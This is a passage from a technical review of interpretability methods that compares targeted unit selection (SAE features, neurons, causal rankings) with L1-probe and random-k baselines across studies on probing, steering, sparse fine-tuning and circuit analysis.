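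Some of those 16 tests had little chance of finding anything. Llama-3.1 hallucinated only 89 times on one dataset, so a fifth of the data would contain about 18 cases. The datasets with more hallucinations gave a fairer test, and they showed no advantage either. All the edits were to a single layer, so edits across several layers might still work. Vankadaru and colleagues report no intervention on the L1 neurons, so it is unclear whether those would have had more effect than the others.

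### Two newer methods against sparse probes

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, matched the number of units when they compared their method with sparse logistic regression. They looked for small groups of SAE features that together identify a concept, such as photographs of a tench (a kind of fish) or one-star restaurant reviews. Their method ranks features by how well each one identifies the concept alone, measured by F1, then takes the top few and counts an example as positive only if all of them are active. For the baseline, they tuned the regression penalty until the number of non-zero weights was equal or close to the number of features their method selected.

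The result depended on the type of SAE. In ReLU SAEs, where a feature is active whenever its own score is positive, the F1 ranking needed far fewer features than the other methods to reach a similar or better result. In Top-K SAEs, where only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features are active at once, regression needed the fewest features, but the F1 ranking usually reached the highest score in the end.

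The rule for combining features may have put regression at a disadvantage. Regression selects features for a weighted sum, and some get negative weights because they indicate that the concept is absent. If Zhang and colleagues also required all of the regression's features to be active, as their description suggests, a useful negative feature would have excluded examples that contain the concept. Also scoring both selections with a refitted probe would show how much of the difference comes from the rule.

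Their results also show why a dense reference is useful. On the image data, a linear classifier trained on the original activations reached an F1 of about 0.998, whereas the best combinations of SAE features reached 0.897 for one type of SAE and 0.752 for another. The classifier's score comes from its training data, so the true gap is probably smaller. Even so, the best selection method may miss much of what the activations contain.

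Knauer and Rodner (2026, *In Search of Grandmother Cells*) looked for single neurons that respond to only one concept. They ran TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, on records of emergency patients and used diagnosis codes as the concepts. They gave each pair of a neuron and a diagnosis two scores. *Surprisal* is high if few other neurons have as much mutual information with the diagnosis. *Selectivity* is the share of the neuron's total surprisal across all diagnoses that belongs to this one. They then chose the pair with the best combination of the two scores.

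They compared this search with two kinds of probe. For the first, they fitted a logistic regression on many neurons and took the neuron that contributed most to the predictions. For the second, they fitted a separate logistic regression for each neuron and took the neuron with the best fit. Neither uses an L1 penalty, but trying every neuron separately serves the same purpose as using an L1 probe to select a single neuron (k = 1). The search beat both, with a top selectivity of 0.73 for a neuron linked to congenital malformations.

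However, Knauer and Rodner judged all the methods on surprisal and selectivity, the two scores that their own search maximises over every possible pair. The neurons chosen by the probes were among those pairs, so they could at best match the search's result. Any of the methods could have won if the test had been which neuron best predicts the diagnosis in new patients.

### When the targeted method wins, ties or loses

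If the targeted units predict clearly better than the L1 units on new data at the same k, the method has found predictive units that a generic search missed. This supports the detection claim and gives some reason to take seriously how the method chooses units. It does not confirm the theory behind the method, because a different theory could lead to the same ranking.

If a selection method only ties with the L1-regularised probe, the detection claim still stands, but the result can't be credited to that method in particular. If random units also tie, as they nearly did at 500 neurons in the medical models, the budget is too large to show anything about the selection, and the experimenter should try a smaller one. If random units do much worse, both methods have found informative units, and the experimenter should check whether they chose the same ones, because two different sets that predict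 equally well would weaken a localisation claim.

A method that uses no labels has done well if it matches one that does. A method may also aim for something other than accuracy. Before training their L1 probe, Dugan and colleagues removed every feature whose written description did not match its activations well enough. This left a detector whose decisions people can check, and for one version of the detector it lowered the AUROC on one test set only from 0.959 to 0.953.

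If a ranking loses to the probe, it missed predictive information that was available in the labels. The chosen units may still predict the concept, but the experimenter can no longer present them as the best place to look for it. The method then needs another justification, most commonly that it is meant to find causes.

### Is L1 an unfair rival for a causal method?

An L1 probe selects units that predict a label, whereas a causal method selects units that change the output. These aims can conflict, so the causal method's units may predict the label less well than the probe's but have a larger effect on the output.

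*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates features whose activations match the words they are associated with from features that push the model towards those words. The second kind steered much better. High activation scores alone predicted steering poorly, even when the feature looked relevant. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also obtained better steering by choosing features according to how much they change the model's confidence in its next word.

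In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) tested rankings based on the same kinds of statistics as the low-compute baselines, such as differences in average activation. They kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with a random choice from ranks 51 to 150. Some of these mixed sets steered better than the original top 100. With 32 attempts, a few would probably do so by luck, but the result still suggests that the exact order matters little within those ranks.

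Liu and colleagues also steered with whole directions rather than selected features. In a test of making Gemma-2-2B's output less toxic, the success rate was 62.5% without steering, 63.5% with the direction of a linear probe, and 70.8% with the difference between class means. In Llama-2-7B the probe did better, at 71.4% compared with 67.9% for the difference of means. A direction that predicts well may therefore steer well or hardly at all.

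The objection is therefore right about detection scores, and a causal method's claim should not depend on its AUROC. It is also the reason to intervene on the L1 units, because an intervention compares both sets on the test the causal method was designed for. L1 units sometimes have an effect. Cavus and colleagues report that suppressing the neurons chosen by their L1 probe shifted accuracy more than suppressing random neurons did. But when Gurnee and colleagues ablated single neurons that probes had chosen for predicting facts about people, such as their occupation, they saw very little effect on the model's answers.

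If the units chosen by a causal method do no better than the L1 probe's units in a causal test, the method's account of what it found is seriously in doubt. Doing better is weaker evidence for the method, because it had information about causal effects that the probe lacked. An experimenter can make the comparison more demanding by adding a simple causal baseline, which ablates each candidate unit separately on the training prompts, ranks the units by how much the answer changes, and keeps the top k.

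## How sparsity alone can produce an apparent gain

When a probe on 50 selected neurons beats a probe on the whole layer, the smaller number of neurons is a confound because it could explain the result instead of the selection method. If a probe on 50 random neurons would also have beaten the whole-layer probe, the selection method explains less of the gain, and perhaps none of it.

### Splitting the gain into three steps

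With random and L1 scores at the same k, the gain over the dense condition (the one that uses every unit) splits into three parts:

S(targeted) − S(dense) = [S(random) − S(dense)] + [S(L1) − S(random)] + [S(targeted) − S(L1)]

The intermediate scores cancel, so the three parts always add up to the total. The first part is the *sparsity effect*, the gain that any k units would have produced on average. The other two parts make up the selection effect. They are the gain from a generic selection based on the labels and the additional gain from the targeted method.

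Here are AUROCs from two invented studies.

| Input to the probe | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 neurons | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 50 random neurons (average) | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 50 L1 neurons | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 50 targeted neurons | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Both studies could report a gain of 0.10 from 50 well-chosen neurons, and readers couldn't tell them apart without the two middle rows. In study A, the steps are +0.06, +0.03 and +0.01, so most of the gain needed no selection and the targeted method barely improves on L1. In study B, the steps are −0.08, +0.10 and +0.08, so cutting the layer down to 50 neurons loses information and the targeted method does much better than L1.

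Derogar Odolou and colleagues have no L1 score for Mistral, but their selected neurons scored 0.028 higher than the residual stream. Random neurons scored 0.032 higher than the residual stream, so the selected neurons did 0.004 worse than random ones. The 0.032 difference is not an effect of sparsity, because every probe had the same number of inputs. The random neurons differed from the residual stream in layer and basis.

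Sparsity alone can produce an apparent gain in at least three ways, depending on whether the score measures prediction, the side effects of an intervention, or how easily the units can be described.

### Fewer inputs, less overfitting

A probe has to estimate a weight for every input, and with few examples those estimates are poor. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) proves that when most inputs are irrelevant, the number of examples needed with an L1 penalty grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. With an L2 penalty, it grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs in the worst case, even if a single input determines the label. Going from a thousand inputs to a million multiplies the number of inputs by a thousand but only doubles its logarithm.

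The L2 penalty does worse because it treats all directions alike. If an experimenter rotates the whole dataset, so that each new input is a mixture of the old ones, an L2 probe trained on the rotated data makes exactly the same predictions as before. It therefore cannot benefit when the label depends on one input rather than on a mixture. The L1 penalty does depend on the axes. The weights (1, 0) have an absolute sum of 1, but rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has an absolute sum of 1.41.

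Ng also trained both kinds of probe on 100 examples with up to 1,000 inputs, only one of which was relevant. As the number of inputs grew, the L1 probe's error stayed low, while the L2 probe's error quickly approached 50%, which is no better than guessing.

In this experiment, the gain from L1 is a selection effect. A random 50 of the 1,000 inputs would include the relevant one in only one draw out of 20. Random subsets can help when many units carry the signal. Take neurons like the random ones in the earlier calculation, which each separate the classes by 0.2 standard deviations and have a pairwise correlation of 0.01. With ideal weights, k of them achieve a separation D. A probe that learns its weights from m examples, half in each class, achieves only about

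D′ = D × √( (1 − k/m) / (1 + 4k/(mD²)) )

This is a standard approximation for linear discriminant analysis, a probe that calculates its weights from the class averages and the correlations between units. The numerator shrinks as k approaches m because the probe has too few examples to estimate the correlations. The denominator grows because each extra unit adds error from estimating its class averages. With 2,000 examples, the AUROCs are as follows.

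| Neurons used (k) | Ideal weights | Weights learned from 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 256 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 1,024 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 1,900 | 0.92 | 0.59 |

If the layer has 1,900 neurons, any 256 of them beat the full set by 0.26. All the neurons in this example are equally good, so the whole gain comes from sparsity. The formula assumes the probe has no penalty on its weights. A well-tuned L2 penalty would make the dense probe much better and the gain much smaller, so researchers should tune the dense probe as carefully as the sparse one.

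### Smaller edits do less damage

When researchers ablate 20 of a model's 300,000 neurons, nearly everything else in the network works as before, so scores on general benchmarks will usually change little whichever 20 they pick. If they report that an edit removed a behaviour and preserved the model's other abilities, those abilities may have survived even if the neurons had been picked at random.

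A training experiment shows that using a random subset of components can produce this kind of benefit. Shalev-Merin (2026), in *Massive Redundancy in Gradient Transport Enables Sparse Online Learning*, trained an image model on five tasks in succession. Such a model tends to get worse at earlier tasks as it learns new ones. When training signals passed through all 12 attention heads in each layer, average forgetting was 0.45. When they passed through six random heads, redrawn at each step, it was 0.22, and average accuracy was about the same (0.401 compared with 0.398). If researchers had used a theory to pick the six heads, they might well have credited the theory with halving the forgetting.

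Researchers can control for this by applying the same edit to k random units and reporting the target behaviour and general benchmarks for each set. If the random edit also leaves the benchmarks intact, only the effect on the target behaviour can be evidence for the targeted units. The edits also need to match in size, because one can be much stronger than another even at equal k.

### Rare units are easier to describe

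Researchers often judge units by how well a short description fits them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) automates this with two language models. The first reads 40 snippets of text on which a unit fires and writes a description. The second uses the description to judge whether the unit fires on other snippets, and its accuracy is the unit's score.

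A unit that fires on one token in 10,000 may respond to a single word or phrase, which is easy to describe, while one active on half of all tokens is unlikely to have a short, accurate description. SAE features fire rarely by design, so when they are compared with ordinary neurons, the units differ in how often they fire as well as in direction.

Paulo and colleagues ran a test that comes close to varying only the firing rate. They counted a neuron as active only on tokens where it was among the k most active neurons, which made it fire less often without changing its direction. The neurons became easier to describe but still scored well below SAE features. Rarer firing therefore explains some of the gap in explanation scores. The features' directions may explain the rest, but some of it could still come from firing rate if the neurons fired more often than the features did.

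*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compares standard SAEs on GPT-2 small with SAEs trained to preserve the model's output. When the two kinds had a similar number of active features per token, their explanation scores did not differ. When they instead raised the model's prediction error by a similar amount, the SAEs trained to preserve output scored higher in two layers. This, too, is what one would expect if the scores depend largely on how many features are active. However, the test used only about 200 features from each SAE, so it could have missed a small difference.

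### Two experiments that separate number from identity

Two studies from 2026 compared different selections of equal size and got opposite results.

*Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (Knittel and Pfister, 2026) tested how much of the earlier network an MLP neuron depends on, using four sizes of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-0.5B. For each target neuron, Knittel and Pfister kept the real activations of some neurons and attention outputs in earlier layers and replaced the rest with their averages. They then used AUROC to measure how well the altered input to the target neuron predicted whether the neuron had originally been active.

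They chose which components to keep in three main ways: by a relevance score, by activation variance alone, and at random. The relevance score multiplies the variance of a component's activation by the squared alignment between the vector the component writes and the vector the target neuron reads. Ranking by variance alone doesn't depend on the target, so it keeps the same components for every target neuron.

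Keeping only the most relevant 5% of components held the AUROC above 0.9 in most layers, while keeping a random 25% gave only about 0.7 to 0.86 in the middle layers of the five models. Ranking by variance alone also did markedly worse than ranking by relevance. The dense condition here is the unmodified model, which is perfect by definition, so sparsity can only have a negative effect. Good selection prevents most of the loss from removing inputs.

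Knittel and Pfister then applied the edits in every layer at once and measured perplexity, which reflects the model's error in predicting text. The relevance score's lead over variance alone began to shrink when they kept fewer than about 10% of components in the two smaller GPT-2 models, 15% in the two larger ones, and 25% in Qwen. The lead shrank at these small budgets probably because errors build up from layer to layer until every selection does badly, whereas in the hallucination studies selected neurons lost their lead at large budgets because random sets caught up.

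Shalev-Merin's main experiments used a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and feeds the activity of its 64 hidden units back into itself. Learning during the sequence requires tracking how each weight has affected each hidden unit through these feedback connections. The full calculation follows all 64 connections into each unit. Shalev-Merin followed only four per unit but kept all the connections in the network.

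The network had to predict the next value of a signal whose behavior changed partway through. The table gives its average error after the change for a sine wave and for the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos.

| Connections followed | Sine wave | Lorenz system |
|---|---|---|
| 4 random | 0.0016 | 0.0156 |
| 4 strongest | 0.0016 | 0.0155 |
| 4 weakest | 0.0014 | 0.0164 |
| All 64 | 0.0006 | 0.036 |

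The error on the sine wave was 0.23 when no connections were followed, so following a few is essential, but which ones are followed makes no clear difference.

In the Lorenz results, following only the four strongest connections reduces the average error from 0.036 to 0.0155. Following four random connections achieves 0.0204 of that 0.0205 improvement, and following the four weakest does nearly as well. Sparsity helps because it makes the calculation more stable. The full calculation went badly wrong in two of the five runs and did about as well as the sparse one in the other three. A researcher who compared only the full calculation with the four strongest connections could wrongly conclude that the strong connections carry the useful information.

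Shalev-Merin explains the result by showing that the recurrent network passes information about equally well in all directions, so any small set of connections gives a fair sample. Attention heads are more specialised. In the image model, training through the six most important heads recovered 95% of the advantage of using all 12, compared with 71% for the six least important. Random heads recovered 78%, but the random set changed at every step while the other two sets stayed fixed, so the fairest comparison is between the most and least important heads.

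Whether selection matters depends on how interchangeable the units are. It may also depend on whether the network can adapt. Knittel and Pfister edited models after training, so the models could not compensate for a missing input, whereas the recurrent network kept learning with the connections it had.

### Random masks in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a new task. To save memory or protect existing abilities, researchers often update only some of the parameters, using a *mask* that marks which ones may change. A random mask that lets the same number of parameters change serves as the random-k control.

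Xu and Zhang (2024) found in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* that random masks work far better than earlier research had suggested, as long as the learning rate is high enough. They fine-tuned the language model OPT-1.3b on 11 datasets and tuned the learning rate for each method. Updating a random 0.1% of the parameters gave an average score of 70.9, compared with 70.2 for updating all of them and 70.8 for LoRA, which trains small added matrices. The sparsest masks needed learning rates as high as 0.1, which made other methods fail. If an experimenter gives a random mask the learning rate that suits full fine-tuning, the control will perform worse than it could, and the effect of selection will look too large.

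The random mask also has to draw from the same parameters as the targeted one. In *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found an easily missed mismatch between the two masks in LoRA. LoRA adds the product of two small matrices, A and B, to each weight matrix it adapts. A parameter's gradient measures how much a small change to it would change the training loss. Because B starts at zero, changing A has no effect at first, so every entry of A has a gradient of zero. A mask that picks the entries with the largest gradients therefore takes them only from B, while an ordinary random mask takes them from both matrices.

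With this mismatch, the model forgot earlier tasks about equally under the two masks. The average rise in loss was 0.437 with the gradient mask and 0.428 with the random one. Sun and colleagues then selected the same number of entries from B for both masks. The rise was now 0.449 with the gradient mask and 0.294 with the random one, and the random mask did better in all seven runs. Choosing by gradient made forgetting worse, although it helped the model fit each new task. About four fifths of the difference in forgetting came from a single medical task, and the results for accuracy were inconclusive.

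In the first comparison, both masks reduced forgetting relative to LoRA without a mask. Testing only the gradient mask against no mask would have made gradient-based selection look successful.

Other studies have found that selection helps. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) selects tokens in the training data and leaves them out of the usual training loss. Its model solved 45.7% of problems from a mathematics competition on the first attempt, compared with 35.0% when a random 10% of tokens were left out. *SliceFine* (2025), by contrast, reports similar accuracy from random masks and contiguous blocks of parameters of the same size.

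*GEM* (2025) reports better results from updating 0.1% of parameters chosen by importance than from updating the same share chosen at random. However, the random mask updated the same number of parameters in every layer, while GEM updated more in some layers than in others. On one sentiment task, GEM scored 89.5 with its own allocation and 85.3 with equal numbers per layer. A random mask with GEM's allocation might therefore close part of the gap.

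*MASKerade* (2026) adds a control that shuffles the importance scores, keeping the same values but assigning them to the wrong weights. On the model Gemma3-1B, masks that started from the true scores did best on all five benchmarks. But for masks that keep two of every four weights, starting from shuffled scores also beat a random start on four of the five. Some of the advantage there seems to come from the spread of the starting values rather than from information about which weights matter.

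### Comparing curves over k

A comparison at one budget k can easily mislead, because the sparsity effect and the selection effect both change with k. It is better to run every selection method at a range of budgets, such as 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on up to the full set, and plot one curve per method. The curves meet at the right-hand end, where every method uses all the units.

At any k, the sparsity effect is the height of the random curve above or below its right-hand end, and the selection effect is the gap between the targeted and random curves. The horizontal distance between the curves shows how much selection reduces the number of neurons needed to reach a given AUROC. In the earlier calculation with invented values, 16 selected neurons and 64 random ones both reached 0.81, a reduction of three quarters.

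Comparing each method at its own best k again mixes the effect of how many units are used with the effect of how they are chosen. If the targeted method peaks at 50 units and the L1 probe at 800, we can't tell from the difference between the peaks which method chooses better units, so we need to compare them at equal k. Readers who want the best possible detector can still find both peaks on the plot.

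### When a small sufficient set is informative

Researchers may reply that finding that a few units are enough is a discovery in itself, however well random units perform. If 16 neurons predict hallucination as well as the whole layer, someone can use them to build a detector that needs little compute. The result also puts an upper limit on how many units the task needs, which is how Knittel and Pfister interpret their sparse sets.

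If random sets of the same size do as well as the chosen units, the finding is about the network rather than those units. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained small language models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and sorting tasks, updating only a random 1% of the parameters. Nearly all of the 20 random masks they tried matched or beat full training.

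The masks' average Jaccard overlap, the number of parameters two masks share divided by the number in either, was 0.005, which is what chance predicts. A researcher who had found only one of these masks through an elaborate search could correctly have said that 1% of the parameters was enough to learn the task, but not that the ability to learn it resided in that 1%.

Showing that a small set is sufficient is stronger evidence about its members when random sets of the same size fail. Adewuyi and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply when random masks covered only 0.01% of the parameters. They did not test masks chosen by importance, so selection might still help at that size. If a selected mask worked at 0.01%, that would be evidence that its parameters are unusually useful, whereas almost any mask would have worked at 1%.

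## Learned features compared with random dictionaries and plain neurons

The controls so far compare different selections from the same candidates. Experiments with SAE features also change the candidates, by replacing the network's neurons with a learned dictionary of directions. Features fire more rarely than neurons and usually outnumber them, so either difference, as well as the learned directions, could explain why 16 features predict a concept better than 16 neurons. Testing a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity shows how much of the improvement remains without learned directions.

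### The SAE objective

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x, with n coordinates, into m feature activations, where m is often 16 to 64 times as large as n:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

The function f sets most of these activations to zero. The decoder then multiplies the direction dⱼ of each remaining feature by its activation and adds the results:

x̂ = b_dec + Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ

In the standard version, training minimises the average over many tokens of

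‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty. The penalty applies to the activations, so a feature can be inactive on one token and active on the next, whereas an L1 probe penalizes the weights, so a unit whose weight reaches zero is excluded for every input. Newer designs limit the number of active features more directly. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of features on each token, BatchTopK SAEs keep a fixed average number across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature.

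The objective rewards only sparse reconstruction of x, with no term for concepts or for what the network does next. Researchers hope that the network stores concepts as directions, with only a few active at a time, so that the best sparse reconstruction will use those directions. They usually judge an SAE by its explained variance, the share of the variation in x that x̂ reproduces. It is hard to check in a real network whether a high score means that the SAE has found the right directions, because nobody knows what those are.

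### A test with known directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation vector by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time to match the data. For each true direction, they looked for the feature with the highest cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles).

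In the first version of the test, all the true directions were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. In the BatchTopK SAE, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any feature. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions.

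In the second version, some directions were thousands of times as common as others, which is closer to the pattern in SAEs trained on language models. Explained variance was about 71%. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

The figure of 7 to 9% makes the SAEs look worse than they were. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all the times a direction is active, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. So an SAE that recovers only the common directions still captures much of a typical activation vector, although it would be a poor tool for finding rare concepts. The first version is better evidence that explained variance can be high when an SAE has found almost nothing.

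A rough calculation shows why this is possible. Given 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest one to any vector typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it. Subtracting the component along that direction removes about 12% of the vector's squared length. Repeating this on the remainder, for 20 steps in total, leaves about 8%, so even a random dictionary could explain over 90% of the variance if the encoder chose its directions well. An SAE's encoder does worse because it chooses all 20 directions at once, but it can still reach 67% without the true directions.

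TopK also came closest in a second synthetic test, where the true directions were correlated. But on real activations it had no special advantage over the random baselines described next, and Korznikov and colleagues attributed its success in the synthetic tests to the simplified setup.

### Freezing parts of the dictionary

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 coordinates, and trained SAEs with 73,728 features. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions, trained on the same data:

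- In the *frozen decoder*, the directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when each unit should fire.
- In the *frozen encoder*, the encoder's weights are random and never change, while the firing thresholds and the directions are learned.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

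The abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for the SAEs), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The baseline scores for interpretability and editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, but the one for probing comes from the frozen decoder. The body of the paper gives the baseline interpretability score as 0.88 rather than 0.87. The table gives the probing and editing results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active units per token, averaged over three training runs.

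| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, 1 unit | Probing, 5 units | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No baseline comes close to the trained SAE on every metric. The soft-frozen decoder is 0.062 behind on probing with one unit, and the frozen decoder is 0.166 behind on editing.

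The editing test replaces some of the unit activations from a text about Paris with those from a text about Tokyo, then checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan and whether it still gives French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of the two success rates. An edit that did nothing would presumably score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. The frozen decoder's gain over that baseline is only about a quarter of the trained SAE's. At layer 19, and in a second model, Llama-3-8B, even the trained SAEs score only 0.51 to 0.53, so near-ties there are not informative.

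The random directions do well at probing. The frozen decoder's improvement over guessing (0.5) is 87% of the trained SAE's with one unit and 85% with five. A single SAE feature that predicts a concept with an accuracy of 0.7 may be a useful detector, but its score is little evidence that training found a meaningful direction, because a search over 73,728 candidates will usually find a random direction that does almost as well.

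Saying that the restricted SAEs match the trained ones overstates the results as a whole. Across three layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAE was significantly better than the restricted version in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The remaining comparisons are not evidence that the two perform equally, because there were only three runs of each kind.

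A random baseline can also fail for technical reasons. In one of the Llama-3-8B experiments, a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and scored 0.500 on probing. Another frozen decoder, which differed only in how its random directions were drawn, scored 0.685. Using only the first as a baseline would have greatly overstated the effect of training.

Researchers can also randomise the network instead of the SAE, then train the SAE on it as usual. This tests whether the SAE's features depend on anything the network has learned.

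### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

The soft-frozen decoder supplies two of the three headline figures, so it matters how random it really is. Let r be the random starting direction of a unit, and let c be the direction of some concept, at right angles to r. The rule allows training to move the unit to

d = 0.8r + 0.6c

This has length 1, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its cosine with r is 0.8, as required, and its cosine with c is 0.6.

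A cosine of 0.6 is very high in 2,304 dimensions. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the concept direction c, and the best of 73,728 random directions reaches only about 0.09. A soft-frozen unit can therefore have a cosine with c about seven times that of the best unit in a truly random dictionary.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary concept lying within reach of any unit is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This is correct if "within reach" means that a unit can point exactly at the concept, but a unit can help detect or edit a concept without pointing exactly at it.

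They also varied the limit, which shows how much this freedom matters. The last row below is a frozen decoder whose directions were drawn the same way as the soft-frozen ones. The frozen decoder in the previous table had random directions drawn to match the spread of the activations. The two have similar probing and editing scores, but the one below has a much lower explained variance (0.430 compared with 0.570).

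| Minimum cosine with the start | Maximum cosine with a direction at right angles | Explained variance | Probing, 1 unit | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Editing scores fall only slightly when the directions are soft-frozen, meaning they can still change a little, but drop sharply when the directions are fully frozen. A good editing score therefore seems to require learned directions, although a small learned component is enough. In single-unit probing, by contrast, fully frozen directions do slightly better than soft-frozen ones.

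The interpretability score measures how well a description predicts when a unit fires, which the encoder determines, and both decoder baselines still train the encoder. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder, only about 30% of units scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Their experiments therefore give good reason to distrust explained variance and single-unit probing as evidence of meaningful features, but much less reason to think that random units are as interpretable as learned ones.

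### The same probe on three sets of units

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) compared SAE features with a dictionary that had no trained parts. The task was to predict from a clinical trial's protocol whether the trial would be completed or stopped early. Shen ran the protocols through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and derived three sets of units from the same layer: 65,536 SAE features, 65,536 random directions, and the layer's own 4,096 coordinates. An L1-regularised probe then selected units from each set.

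The probe had a balanced accuracy of 64.8% with 162 SAE features and 62.9% with 162 random directions. The difference of 1.8 points (after rounding) has a 95% interval of −1.2 to 4.9, so there may be no real difference. In a second task, Shen used a Lasso, the squared-error version of an L1 probe, to predict how many people a trial would enrol. The average error was 363 people with 107 SAE features, 379 with 107 random directions, and 361 with 408 random directions. In this task, the Lasso predicted just as well with random directions as with SAE features, but it needed more of them.

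SAE features were easier to name. One language model wrote a name for each selected unit, and a second used only that name to try to pick out the passages on which the unit was active. In the trial-completion task, 46% of the SAE features had names that passed this test, compared with 25% of the layer's coordinates and 20% of the random directions. However, the SAE features seem to have had an advantage, because Shen's probe was limited to features whose names had already passed a similar test on other text, and the paper describes no such filter for the other two sets.

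Another of Shen's experiments avoids this problem. Experts had annotated the entry requirements of 1,000 trials with 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or alcohol abuse. For each attribute, Shen chose the best single SAE feature, random direction and layer coordinate on half of the trials and tested them on the other half. SAE features detected 58 attributes with an F1 above 0.5, random directions 19, and the layer's coordinates 5. The random dictionary was as large as the SAE, so size can't explain the gap between those two. This is good evidence that training an SAE produces better single-unit detectors for specific concepts, even though it made little difference to predictions that pooled over a hundred units.

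Shen's "dense neurons" are the coordinates of a layer's 4,096-dimensional output, whereas this report uses "neurons" to mean the coordinates of an MLP's hidden layer, which is several times wider. Shen also kept only the two largest values on each token, which left the probe with 96 candidates, compared with 1,520 SAE features and 38,115 random directions. The poor performance of "dense neurons" in this study is therefore not evidence about MLP neurons.

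### Neurons as a baseline for circuits

The same confusion affected research on circuits, which are small sets of units that together produce a behaviour. An MLP block's final matrix, the down-projection, combines the neurons' activations into the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons with SAEs used the coordinates of this output vector instead of the neurons.

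Their test used sentences such as "The parents…", which the model should continue with "are" rather than "is". They kept the real activations of the units in a circuit and set all the others to their averages. Let m be the average gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb. The circuit's faithfulness is

(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every unit is set to its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also did the reverse, averaging out the circuit and keeping everything else. If the circuit is complete, this second score is 0, because the remaining units can't do the job without it.

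In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates with the same scores. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes the network's computations more likely to align with individual neurons than with output coordinates.

SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller than neuron circuits until Arora and colleagues also changed how they ranked the units. The usual method, integrated gradients, estimates a unit's effect by averaging over several steps between two inputs, which makes it noisy in deep networks. They replaced it with RelP, which treats the network as linear around the current input and needs only one pass. With this ranking, about 200 neurons were almost perfectly faithful and complete, and SAE features no longer had an advantage. RelP helped neurons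 much more than it helped SAE features, so under the older ranking alone, a weakness of the ranking method would have looked like a weakness of neurons.

Neurons also have practical advantages, since they need no separate training and leave no reconstruction error. An SAE only approximates the activations, so an SAE circuit often has to include an error term for whatever the SAE missed, and that term has no interpretation. Arora and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare new dictionary methods with MLP neurons.

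It is less clear how far this result extends beyond short, templated sentences. Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron may have several functions across a large body of text but perform only one on any given input. That would make neurons better units for tracing a circuit on one task than for detecting a concept across varied text, where their other functions would cause false positives.

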